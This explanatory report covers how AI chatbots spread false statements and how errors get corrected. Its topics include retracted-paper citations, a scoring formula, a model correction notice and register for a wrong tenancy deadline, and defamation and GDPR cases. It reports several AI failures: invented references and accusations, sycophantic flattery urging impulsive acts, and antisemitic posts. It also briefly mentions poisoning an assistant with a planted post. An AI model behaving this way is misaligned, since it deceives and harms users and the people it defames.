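| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 of 93 | 5 of 93 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 of 93 | 15 of 93 |
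| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 of 93 | 82 of 93 |

Each question described a retracted paper, so naming that paper was correct and the error was omitting the retraction warning. DeepSeek-V3 almost never used a retracted paper, but only because it made up references instead, so a test that counted only retracted papers would have ranked it first.

### A score for using retracted papers

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a retraction-aware score for AI systems that do scientific research:

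Rₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim)

If a system's report has 40 supporting citations and two of them cite retracted papers without a warning, the score is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. A third retracted paper that the report discusses as a known fraud would not lower the score. Citations that support no claim don't count either, so a system can't raise its score by adding irrelevant references. If a report has no supporting citations, the formula divides by 1 instead of 0.

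A score of 0.95 is low because retractions are rare. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998 without checking for retractions. A score of 0.95 means that one citation in 20 is an unmarked retracted paper, compared with one in 500 at 0.998. The score is therefore most useful on subjects where retractions are common.

The score also has weaknesses that Yao and colleagues' results expose. An invented paper has no retraction, so a model that makes up all its references scores a perfect 1, as does a model that cites nothing. A model can still raise its score by adding relevant papers, since the same two retracted papers among 400 supporting citations give 0.995. The formula also treats every citation alike, though a retracted trial may decide a conclusion or have no effect on it. Anyone who uses the score should also report the share of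 references that exist and the number of supporting citations.

A repeated error can be hard to notice among unrelated questions, just as a retracted paper can be hard to notice among extra citations. An assistant could give the wrong appeal deadline to every tenant who asked for it, and its score on a million ordinary questions would hardly change.

### Making retractions readable by software

The NISO recommendations try to keep the warning attached to a paper wherever it goes. They are voluntary and date from June 2024, which is too late to have affected most of the citations in these studies. A publisher that follows them takes these steps:

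1. It puts "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. The colon matters, because a dental paper might really be called "Retracted Teeth".
2. It prints a watermark across the PDF and adds the date of the retraction.
3. It publishes the notice as a separate document that anyone can read free of charge, and links the notice and the paper in both directions.
4. It records the retraction in metadata, the structured description that software reads. For the retracted paper, NISO lists 23 items, of which eight are always essential.
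5. It notifies the indexes and archives that received the original, and considers telling others, such as preprint servers, reviewers and the authors' employers.

Where feasible, the publisher should also inform those responsible for works that rely heavily on the paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. They then decide what to do about their own work. Indexes should make the retraction obvious on the screen and in any reference that a user downloads, which would prevent the problem with the batch of 47 records.

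Checking for retractions depends mostly on the DOI. Crossref, the main organisation that registers DOIs for research papers, lets a publisher record that one document retracts another. It has also acquired the Retraction Watch database, which lists retractions that publishers may have failed to record properly. A reference manager or an AI tool can check a paper's DOI against both sources before using the paper. The check is harder without a DOI, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably missed many older papers for this reason.

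Even a label in the title seems to help AI models recognise retracted papers. Three papers in Thelwall's set of supposedly valid articles turned out to be retracted, and each title began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full texts, the three models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but the same models had missed more than 80% of the famous retracted papers when the title and abstract carried no such label.

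### Copies of a chatbot's answer

Nobody can trace copies of a chatbot's answer the way Xu and colleagues traced citations, because the answer has no DOI. The 30,000 false answers about the appeal deadline also vary in wording, and a leaflet that repeats one seldom names the chatbot as its source. The exception is a conversation shared through a public link, because the provider controls that page and can put a warning at the top.

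For everything else, the company can give an identifier to the error instead of to each answer. In the charity's list of confirmed errors, the wrong deadline might be number 2026-014, with a link to the court's rule. Other deployers could load the list into their systems, and software could check each new answer against it before a user sees it.

The identifier makes the error easy to refer to, but copies are still hard to find because software has to recognise a false claim by its meaning, whereas it can match a DOI exactly. If the charity searches 10,000 web pages about tenancy appeals, 100 of which repeat the wrong deadline, its software might correctly flag 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 pages. More than half the flagged pages would then not contain the error, perhaps because they describe a different appeal that does have a 30-day limit. A person therefore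 has to check every match before the charity writes to any website owner.

With 189 matches, that is a day or two of work. With thousands, the charity should start with pages that others are likely to copy, such as a city council's advice page or a template letter. It should also prioritize pages that give only the wrong deadline, because nothing else on them would correct the reader, just as a meta-analysis with few trials has little other data to offset a retracted one.

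If website owners responded to the emails like the review authors whom Avenell and colleagues contacted about retracted research, about one in ten would correct the page within a year. The real share could be higher, because changing a number on a web page takes minutes, while correcting a systematic review means redoing the analysis and persuading a journal to publish it. But many pages will stay wrong, and their owners may be impossible to find.

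| | Retracted paper | False chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the original | The DOI is the same everywhere | The wording varies, so the company must identify the claim |
| Finding copies | Citations name their source | Copies seldom do |
| Knowing who read it | The journal usually can't tell | The company may have logs |
| Time to confirm the error | Often years | Hours or days, for a published rule |
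| Stopping the source | The paper stays available with a mark | The company can stop the system from repeating the claim |

An AI company is better placed than a journal in the last three respects. If the charity's email reaches the advice centre before the leaflet goes to print, the community website will have no reprint for another assistant to retrieve.

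## Writing the public notice and keeping the record

The charity can't email people who read the advice centre's leaflet, or tenants whose conversations it has already deleted. A notice on its website may be the only correction they can find. The notice also gives other website owners a page to link to when they correct their own copies.

### What the notice must contain

Academic journals have detailed rules for such notices. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises journals, issued new retraction guidelines in 2025. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complains that some notices give no reason for the retraction. *La retractación de artículos científicos* (Gómez, 2026) summarises what COPE and a committee of medical editors require. A notice must be labelled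 as a retraction, name whoever made the decision, explain the reasons objectively, link to the original and be free to read. It shouldn't imply bad intent that nobody has established, because its purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish authors.

The American Press Institute advises newspapers to give both the incorrect and the correct information in a correction. It warns that the temptation to downplay a mistake produces "foggy" corrections. The notice "We have improved our answers about legal deadlines" would be foggy because a tenant who read it wouldn't learn that the 30-day deadline was wrong.

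A chatbot's notice needs more detail than either, because readers have no original article to compare it with.

| Element | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The false statement | Recognise the answer they received |
| The true statement and its source | Check it for themselves |
| Products, versions and languages | Tell whether their assistant gave the answer |
| Dates | Tell whether they asked during that period |
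| Estimated number of false answers | Judge the scale of the error |
| Cause, as far as anyone knows it | Look for the same fault in other systems |
| Repair | See what has changed and what hasn't |
| Remaining error rate | Decide whether to keep checking answers |
| What to do now | Limit the harm |

Staff can estimate the number of false answers from a sample. The assistant gave 120,000 answers about the deadline over three months. If staff read 400 of them, chosen at random, and 100 are false, the estimated share is 25%, or 30,000 answers. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), about 4.2 percentage points, so the true number is probably between 25,000 and 35,000. If the logs cover only the last 30 days, the notice should make clear that the figure for earlier months is an assumption.

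The charity shouldn't delay the notice until the provider finds the cause. COPE's guidance tells editors not to wait for a university's investigation if they are confident that an article is unreliable (quoted by COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE*, 2026). COPE wants notices "as soon as possible" but sets no time limit. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many faulty papers, told Retraction Watch that this is too vague and that a few weeks should be enough. Even one week is too long for the appeal deadline error, because the 15-day limit would expire for about 2,300 more misinformed tenants.

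The notice should also state how the error was discovered. COPE allows journals to name an outsider who raised the problem, with that person's permission. In *A Personal Note on “Retraction Notes”*, Matsubara (2025) wants the title of a retraction notice to show when the authors asked for the retraction, so that readers don't assume misconduct. A company that finds and reports its own error deserves similar recognition.

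### How few errors newspapers correct

Good rules don't guarantee corrections. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, followed 1,220 newspaper stories in which the newspapers' sources had found factual errors. He reports in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that the papers published corrections for 23 of them, just under 2%. Only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about an error, but even among the 130 stories whose sources said they had complained, four received a correction.

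Many of the errors seemed too minor to correct, so these figures don't show that newspapers ignored 98% of serious mistakes. The research also dates from the 2000s. Its most useful finding for an AI company may be that journalists overestimated how often errors were corrected. Most of the American editors and reporters surveyed thought that a correction "always" followed a detected error. A company should therefore count its confirmed errors and its notices, and publish both numbers, instead of relying on its staff's impressions.

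A large number of notices isn't a sign of poor accuracy. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years, though its reporting almost certainly hadn't become that much less accurate. Ranking AI companies by how many errors they announce will therefore penalise the most open ones.

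### What AI companies have published

Five notices since 2024 show what AI companies tend to disclose after a failure. Only Google's notice is about false statements. The other four are about a model's behaviour or the quality of its output, so the companies had no true statement to supply.

Google's statement *AI Overviews* responded to ridicule of the AI-written summaries in its search results. One summary relied on a satirical article about eating rocks, which a geological software company had republished. Others repeated forum advice, such as using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google announced more than a dozen technical improvements. It also reported that summaries broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary, but those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the figure is not an error rate. On accuracy, Google said only that the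 summaries were on par with another search feature, and gave no number for either.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more safeguards. Willison (2025) recalls calling it "relatively thin" and likens the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good report on a service outage. The second notice explains that OpenAI had trained the model with a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it. The notice gives the dates of the release and the reversal, but it doesn't advise people who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

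Anthropic's notices from September 2025 show why a public notice should state the period that a number covers. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated updates, attributed poor answers to two bugs, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 over a month. Anthropic's later, fuller account described three bugs, one of which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Both figures can be true, but few readers would have guessed the hourly peak from the monthly figure.

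xAI apologised in July 2025 after Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement at length. xAI blamed an update that was live for 16 hours, reproduced the instructions at fault and published the new system prompt. It did not say how many such replies Grok had posted.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes and gives the dates and models involved. One was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer in most cases. Anthropic compensated all subscribers by resetting their usage limits, but did not suggest that programmers recheck code from those weeks.

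| Element | Google, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | xAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement or fault | Two examples | Yes | Yes | In general terms | Yes |
| True statement | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Product and version | Product only | Yes | Yes | Product only | Yes |
| Dates | Approximate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
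| Number of answers | No | No | A share, for one model and hour | No | No |
| Cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remaining error rate | No | No | No | No | No |
| Advice about past answers | No | No | No | No | No |

The companies explained causes and repairs well, which reassures future users. They did not explain how likely past users were to have received a bad answer or what to do about it, which is what those users most need to know. This omission matters less when a chatbot has been rude or forgetful than it would if the chatbot had given someone a wrong deadline.

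### Arguments for unannounced fixes

Errors that are too numerous to announce one by one can be grouped, so their number doesn't justify fixing them without a notice. Google says it makes changes that improve many answers at once rather than simply fixing queries one by one. It may therefore not know every answer that a change has corrected. When a publisher retracts hundreds of papers at once, COPE asks that each notice identify its paper as one of a group with the same problem.

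A stronger argument against a public notice is that it can spread a false accusation. If the assistant told 20 people that a man was a convicted fraudster, a notice with his name could spread the accusation to thousands. A model trained on the notice might also learn to connect him with fraud, as the experiments on negated claims suggest. The company should write privately to the 20 people and publish an entry without his name, unless he wants to be named. Similarly, Gómez notes that journals may remove a paper completely in rare cases, such as a serious breach of privacy, but should still explain why and keep the paper's basic details if possible.

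Notices can also help manipulators. If the charity reveals that a single planted blog post caused its assistant's false statement, someone may plant another. The charity can withhold the method until the repair is complete and still disclose what the false statement was, since that disclosure gives an attacker little help.

Lawyers may object that a notice admits fault. The charity can reduce this risk by stating facts without assigning blame, as journals do. Publishing no notice is also risky, because the volunteer's report would still show that the charity knew about the error.

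The main argument against unannounced fixes is that they leave past users misinformed, but they also remove evidence of the error. Google said that many screenshots of absurd AI summaries were fake, and encouraged people to check by running the search themselves. But once Google has fixed an answer, that check makes a genuine screenshot look fake. A public list of confirmed errors would protect both Google and the people who reported real ones.

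Some news organisations also "scrub" errors online, sometimes by deleting a whole story without explanation, according to the journalist Craig Silverman, cited in Nieman Reports. The Washington Post rejects this practice in its policy, recognising an "affirmative obligation to make corrections, not just to avoid repeating them".

Companies also misjudge which changes are worth announcing. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later promised to announce even subtle changes.

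### When to publish

These arguments justify grouping minor errors and leaving out some details, but they seldom justify silence about a serious error. The severity test for incoming reports can also serve as the test for what to publish.

| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Confirmed urgent error that more than one user received | An individual notice, within a day |
| Credible report of an urgent error that staff can't settle within a day | A provisional warning |
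| False accusation against a private person | An entry without the name, unless the person asks for a named notice |
| Confirmed routine error that at least 100 people received | One line in a monthly list, with the false and true statements |
| One-off slip, or a routine error that fewer people received | A number in the monthly total |
| Report that staff rejected or couldn't reproduce | No notice, but a number in the total of reports |

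The cut-offs of one day and 100 people are judgment calls, and a small charity might choose different ones. A harmful error that happens only once still calls for a private message to the person who received it.

The provisional warning is modeled on journals' expressions of concern. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists the conditions for issuing one, including significant and credible concerns when the evidence of misconduct is inconclusive. COPE recommends one when an investigation will take some time, such as several months. Someone with 15 days left to file an appeal needs a warning much sooner. When staff finish checking, they should replace the warning with a correction, withdraw it, or state that they couldn't settle the question.

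### A notice for the appeal deadline

Suppose the volunteer reports the error on 8 March 2026, and staff confirm it and block the answer that day. They test the block overnight and publish this notice the next morning:

> **Correction 2026-014: You have 15 days to appeal a tenancy decision, not 30** (9 March 2026)
>
> If your decision is less than 15 days old, file your appeal by the 15th day, without waiting for other documents. If the 15 days have passed, call us today, because you may be able to ask the court for more time. Between 8 December 2025 and 8 March 2026, the assistant on our website wrongly told people that they had 30 days to appeal. We are sorry. The limit is 15 days from the date of the decision, according to the court's page on tenancy appeals (linked here). Other kinds of appeal may have different limits. We estimate that the assistant gave the wrong deadline about 30,000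 times, and probably between 25,000 and 35,000. We are emailing everyone we can identify. A volunteer reported the error on 8 March. It appears to come from the language model that another company supplies to us (name and version here), but we don't yet know how the model learned it. We have told the supplier, but other services that use this model may still give the wrong deadline. Our assistant now links to the court's page instead of giving a deadline. It gave no false deadline in 3,000 test questions, so we expect fewer than about 1 in 1,000 answers to be wrong. Please rely on the court's page. If you have told anyone else that the limit is 30 days, or printed it, please pass on this correction. We will add any changes below, with the date.

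The advice comes first because some readers have only hours left to act. The headline includes "not 30" in the same sentence as the correct deadline, in case someone later trains a model on the page.

The notice also has to be where people will see it. The American Press Institute describes the British idea of "due prominence", under which a correction should be as prominent as the original article. The false deadline appeared in the assistant's answers, so a link at the bottom of the website isn't prominent enough. The charity should also show the headline inside the assistant whenever someone asks about appeals, for at least the next few weeks.

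### A register that keeps old entries

The charity can publish its list of confirmed errors as a register that people can search and other companies' software can download. Each entry needs the same fields, because consistent records are much easier to analyse. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026) notes that journals' notices vary so much in detail and terminology that they are hard to analyse systematically. The Retraction Watch database records the reasons for each notice, so *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* could identify 886 notices that mentioned conflicts of interest. NISO's recommendations list 20 fields for a retraction notice, eight of them essential, according to CHORUS (2024).

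| Field | Entry for the deadline error |
|---|---|
| Identifier and link | 2026-014, with a link to the notice |
| Status | Confirmed. Answer blocked, model repair pending |
| True statement and source | The limit is 15 days, with a link to the court's rule |
| False statement | The limit is 30 days |
| Scope | Tenancy appeals only, in this court's area |
| Product, model version and languages | The charity's assistant and the supplier's model |
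| Dates | First known false answer, first report, block, repair, emails to users, notice |
| Estimated false answers and method | 30,000 (25,000–35,000), from a sample of 400 |
| Severity | Urgent |
| Cause | Model weights, origin unknown |
| Latest test | No false answers to 3,000 questions, 8–9 March 2026 |
| People contacted | 24,000 |
| Related entries | The supplier's own entry, and those of other deployers |
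| History | Every earlier version of the entry, with the date and reason for each change |

The history field matters because notices can also be wrong or incomplete. In *Correction to “RETRACTION”* (2026), the journal *Ibrain* added a section to a published retraction notice after a co-author told the journal that they had not known of the problems behind the retraction and had not agreed to it. The journal marked the new text as a later addition, so readers can tell what the first version contained. Similarly, Anthropic added another model to those affected in the 12 September 2025 update on its incident page and left the 9 September entry below it.

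The charity should never delete or overwrite an entry. If the court changes the limit to 20 days next year, staff should add the new limit and the date it takes effect. A tenant who missed an appeal in February 2026 may still need to prove which deadline applied then and what the assistant was telling people.

Anyone who builds training data from the register should leave out the false-statement field, which is easy if every entry keeps it separate. The register can't include the name of the man falsely accused of fraud, but other deployers' software can't check for the accusation without it, so the provider has to send them his details privately.

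## What courts and regulators require once an error is reported

The charity's register records that a volunteer reported the wrong deadline on 8 March 2026 and that staff blocked the answer the same day. If they had left the assistant running until April, a tenant who got the false answer on 20 March could have used the 8 March entry to show that the charity already knew about the error. Lawyers call this being "on notice", and it matters because many legal claims depend on what an organisation knew, or should have known, when it did the harm.

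A tenant who lost her appeal might sue the charity for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm. The man whom a chatbot called a fraudster would more likely sue for defamation, which is a false statement to other people that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence to win damages for defamation. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", a legal term meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

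These rules fit chatbots badly because no employee wrote the false sentence or saw it before the user did, though at least one employee knows about the error once someone reports it. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead look at the company's conduct, including whether it recklessly failed to correct false statements after being notified of them.

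### The American lawsuits

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) gives three independent reasons for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any harm.

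Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to make things up. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also needed clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. He had none. Because he had never asked for a correction, the case offers little guidance on a company that receives a report and ignores it.

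Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's AI systems kept making false statements about him after he complained. By his account, he wrote on X in December 2023 that Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, had tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but two months later she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit covers 22 statements that he dates between 14 August and 17 October, the first of them two days after the second letter. They include accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

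In July 2026, the Delaware judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI (Adams, 2026). She noted that courts have treated a refusal to retract a false statement as possible evidence of actual malice. But when the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the statement had the guilty knowledge. Google objected that the complaint did not quote Starbuck's letters to the company and that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams replied that Starbuck might still prove that the letters identified these falsehoods and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but didn't.

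The ruling is a limited defeat for Google, because at this stage Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win. She even let stand his claim that 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about him, a figure that came from Google's own chatbot. Chatbots readily invent such details, so the number is very weak evidence. At trial he will also need clear and convincing proof of malice. But the ruling means a company can't count on ending a case early by pointing out that complaints went to the wrong department.

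Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over false claims by its chatbot, including that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, so the case set no precedent. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a review of five disputes by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, reports that Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and false answers, and that the settlement amount is secret.

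Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim than either man. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), the company does not have to meet the public-figure standard and can point to cancelled contracts. 報新聞 reports that the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. By mid-November, the outlet had found no ruling on whether the summary was defamatory, and no award of damages in any of the five disputes.

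James Keene, a former FBI operative, has made the clearest allegation that an AI system repeated a false statement after the company was notified. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the complaint he filed in October 2026, after a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says that he complained that month and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". He alleges that an overview repeated the life sentence claim in June 2026, this time naming the town, and that others that summer and autumn called him a drug and gun dealer and a "kingpin". Google had not yet responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it.

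If Keene can prove the dates, his case over the life sentence claim is much stronger than his case over the claim that he sold guns. Google would have known for a year that the life sentence claim was false. His 2025 complaints could not have alerted Google to the gun claim, because it had not yet appeared in any overview.

Companies' main defence is the disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings, and Goldman observes that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if warnings are always enough. The judges in the Starbuck and Keene cases declined to decide the matter until they had evidence of which warnings users saw. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that a disclaimer can't waive liability, because the person users read about hasn't accepted it, even if the users have. He also points out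 that rumours can be defamatory even though everyone knows they are unreliable.

### Blocking a falsehood after notice

In 2023, Volokh proposed a way to apply the malice rule to AI in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy). If someone told a company that its system had invented a conviction and a newspaper quotation about him, staff would check whether the quotation existed. If it didn't, they would add the false claim to a table, and a program would compare each new answer with the table before the user saw it. A company that did not do this fairly promptly would be letting the system repeat a statement the company knew to be false. A company that took reasonable steps would be safe from a claim of knowing defamation, even if some repetitions got through.

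Two comparisons support the proposal. A bookshop can be liable for a book it did not write once it learns that the book is libellous. A reporter who hears from the subject of a story that an accusation is false has to look into it. In a 1989 case, the US Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice against a newspaper that had access to tapes contradicting its story but never listened to them. Under that precedent, a company could not avoid liability by deliberately leaving complaints unread.

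A crude filter can block true statements and affect strangers who share a name, as ChatGPT's filter on names showed. Volokh accepts that any filter will block some harmless answers and miss some false ones. But he argues that if a company's model can pass a bar exam, courts should make the company prove that the model can't recognise one accusation about one person, rather than assume it can't.

Paraphrase is a harder problem, as Starbuck's list shows. One claim, that he took part in the Capitol riot, appears four times in two weeks, and Volokh's table might well have caught the later three. But the list also includes false claims that he shot a man in the leg, lied about military service and neglected his children. Blocking each falsehood after a complaint would not stop the system from inventing new ones. When a system keeps inventing crimes about someone, a better rule is to withhold any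 claim of wrongdoing by that person unless the system has retrieved a page that supports it.

Volokh also acknowledges, in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that allowing any such claims will bring many more, including unfounded ones. He would not make companies investigate genuine disputes, such as when a system accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the accused person denies it. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* would go further and require a complaint to identify the exact prompt and output and explain why the claim is false. This would spare companies from vague demands, but it would also exclude a man who hears from a neighbour that a chatbot called him a fraudster and has never seen the conversation. If the company has logs, it can find the wording more easily than he can.

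### What a prompt correction earns

Many American states have retraction statutes, which limit what a person can recover for defamation if the publisher corrects the statement or if the person never asked for a correction. Under Georgia's statute, the ABA Journal reports, the judge held that Walters could not get punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, because he had not requested a correction or retraction.

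The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a model law from 1993, limits the damages a publisher owes if it corrects a false statement. A few states, including North Dakota and Washington, have adopted versions of it. Under the model text, if the publisher issues a correction within 45 days of a request, the person can recover only provable economic losses. To qualify, the correction must refer to the false statement and be published in a way that is reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience.

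For a newspaper, that means printing the correction where readers will see it. A chatbot's accusation might reach 20 people, each in a private conversation. A line on a corrections page would reach hardly any of them, and an unannounced fix would reach none. If a court applied the test literally, the surest way to meet it would be to message all 20, and both they and the accused man need that to happen.

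It is uncertain how many of these statutes cover chatbots. The model law applies to publications of every kind, but California's statute protects only news publications and broadcasters. None of them helps the misinformed tenants, because stating a wrong deadline is not defamation.

### A German ruling on AI Overviews

In Germany a person can get a court order against a false statement without proving anyone was at fault. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview that began "Yes". It said the publisher was known for dubious practices and lured customers into subscriptions. Google's system had mixed in details about unrelated companies, and the first page the overview cited did not mention the publisher.

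The judgment, LG München I (2026), records what happened to the complaint:

- On 2 February the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google, by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used.
- On 10 February, according to the publisher, a search still produced a similar text.
- On 24 February, 22 days after the first letter, Google asked for more information.

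In May the court banned Google from repeating eight claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the system had put the answer in its own words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The usual protections for hosts and search engines therefore did not apply. As a further reason, PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) stresses that the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims, so the publisher would have had nobody to sue if Google were not responsible. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes the theory of liability as far from ordinary, although the falsehood itself was ordinary.

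The court did not need to decide whether Google must check an overview only after a complaint, since the publisher had complained twice. For ordinary search results, German law lets Google act only on obvious violations. The court refused to apply that standard to overviews because Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

The false text had disappeared by the time of the judgment, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The court still banned the claims because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they reappeared and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again.

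Google may still repeat one of the challenged claims, about the publisher's work with a debt-collection company, because the publisher failed to show that it was false. The order is only an interim one from a regional court. It forbids Google to repeat the claims it covers but doesn't require Google to tell people who read the January text that it was wrong.

Another German court, the Hamburg Regional Court, had already issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025, after its chatbot Grok falsely said that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers.

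### The right to have personal data corrected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected "without undue delay" (Article 16), whether or not the error damages their reputation. Article 5(1)(d) also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. An organisation normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can extend this by two months for complex requests.

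Article 19 is less well known but may matter more here. It requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell each recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If chatbot users count as recipients, a provider that corrects the fraud accusation must also tell the 20 people who read it, which would take very little effort if it has logs and email addresses. Regulators would first have to accept this reading, and a provider could object that keeping conversations to find recipients conflicts with the GDPR's limits on storage.

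The privacy group noyb has tested the right to correction against OpenAI. It filed its first complaint in Austria in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told the person that it could not correct the answer. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

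That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man with no public role. ChatGPT had generated a false story that he was serving 21 years for murdering two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped giving this answer once it could search the web, but noyb argued that this was not enough because the false data might remain inside the model. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

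Regulators disagree about whether language models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they store none as such, so people's rights apply to the system's output. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said later that year that it depends on the model. Reliably blocking the false answer would be enough under Hamburg's view, but under the Board's view a person might be able to demand a change to the model's weights, which is slower and can make other answers worse.

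### Wrong advice that defames nobody

Neither defamation law nor the GDPR covers the appeal deadline, because it is a fact about a rule, not a person. The nearest precedent is a small claims case in Canada. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him to buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such arrangement and refused to pay.

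In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer named Moffatt. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". The correct policy was on another page of the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which page to trust. Moffatt received about 800 Canadian dollars.

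In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the passenger did not have to show that anyone had warned the airline about its chatbot. A deployer can therefore be liable for the first wrong answer, and ignoring a report only makes its position worse. The decision does not bind other courts, and a charity giving free information may owe a lesser duty of care than an airline selling tickets. Still, a tenant who missed her appeal because she relied on the charity's chatbot could make much the same argument. The charity could not defend itself by blaming the model's provider, though it might be able to recover the money from the provider under their contract.

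European product law will be little help to her. The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for the loss of a legal right.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) find few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and those mostly bind particular professions or state bodies. They argue for a new duty on providers of general-purpose models to reduce "careless speech", meaning confident answers with subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or missing viewpoints. Providers would also have to draw on more representative sources and settle what counts as true through open, democratic processes.

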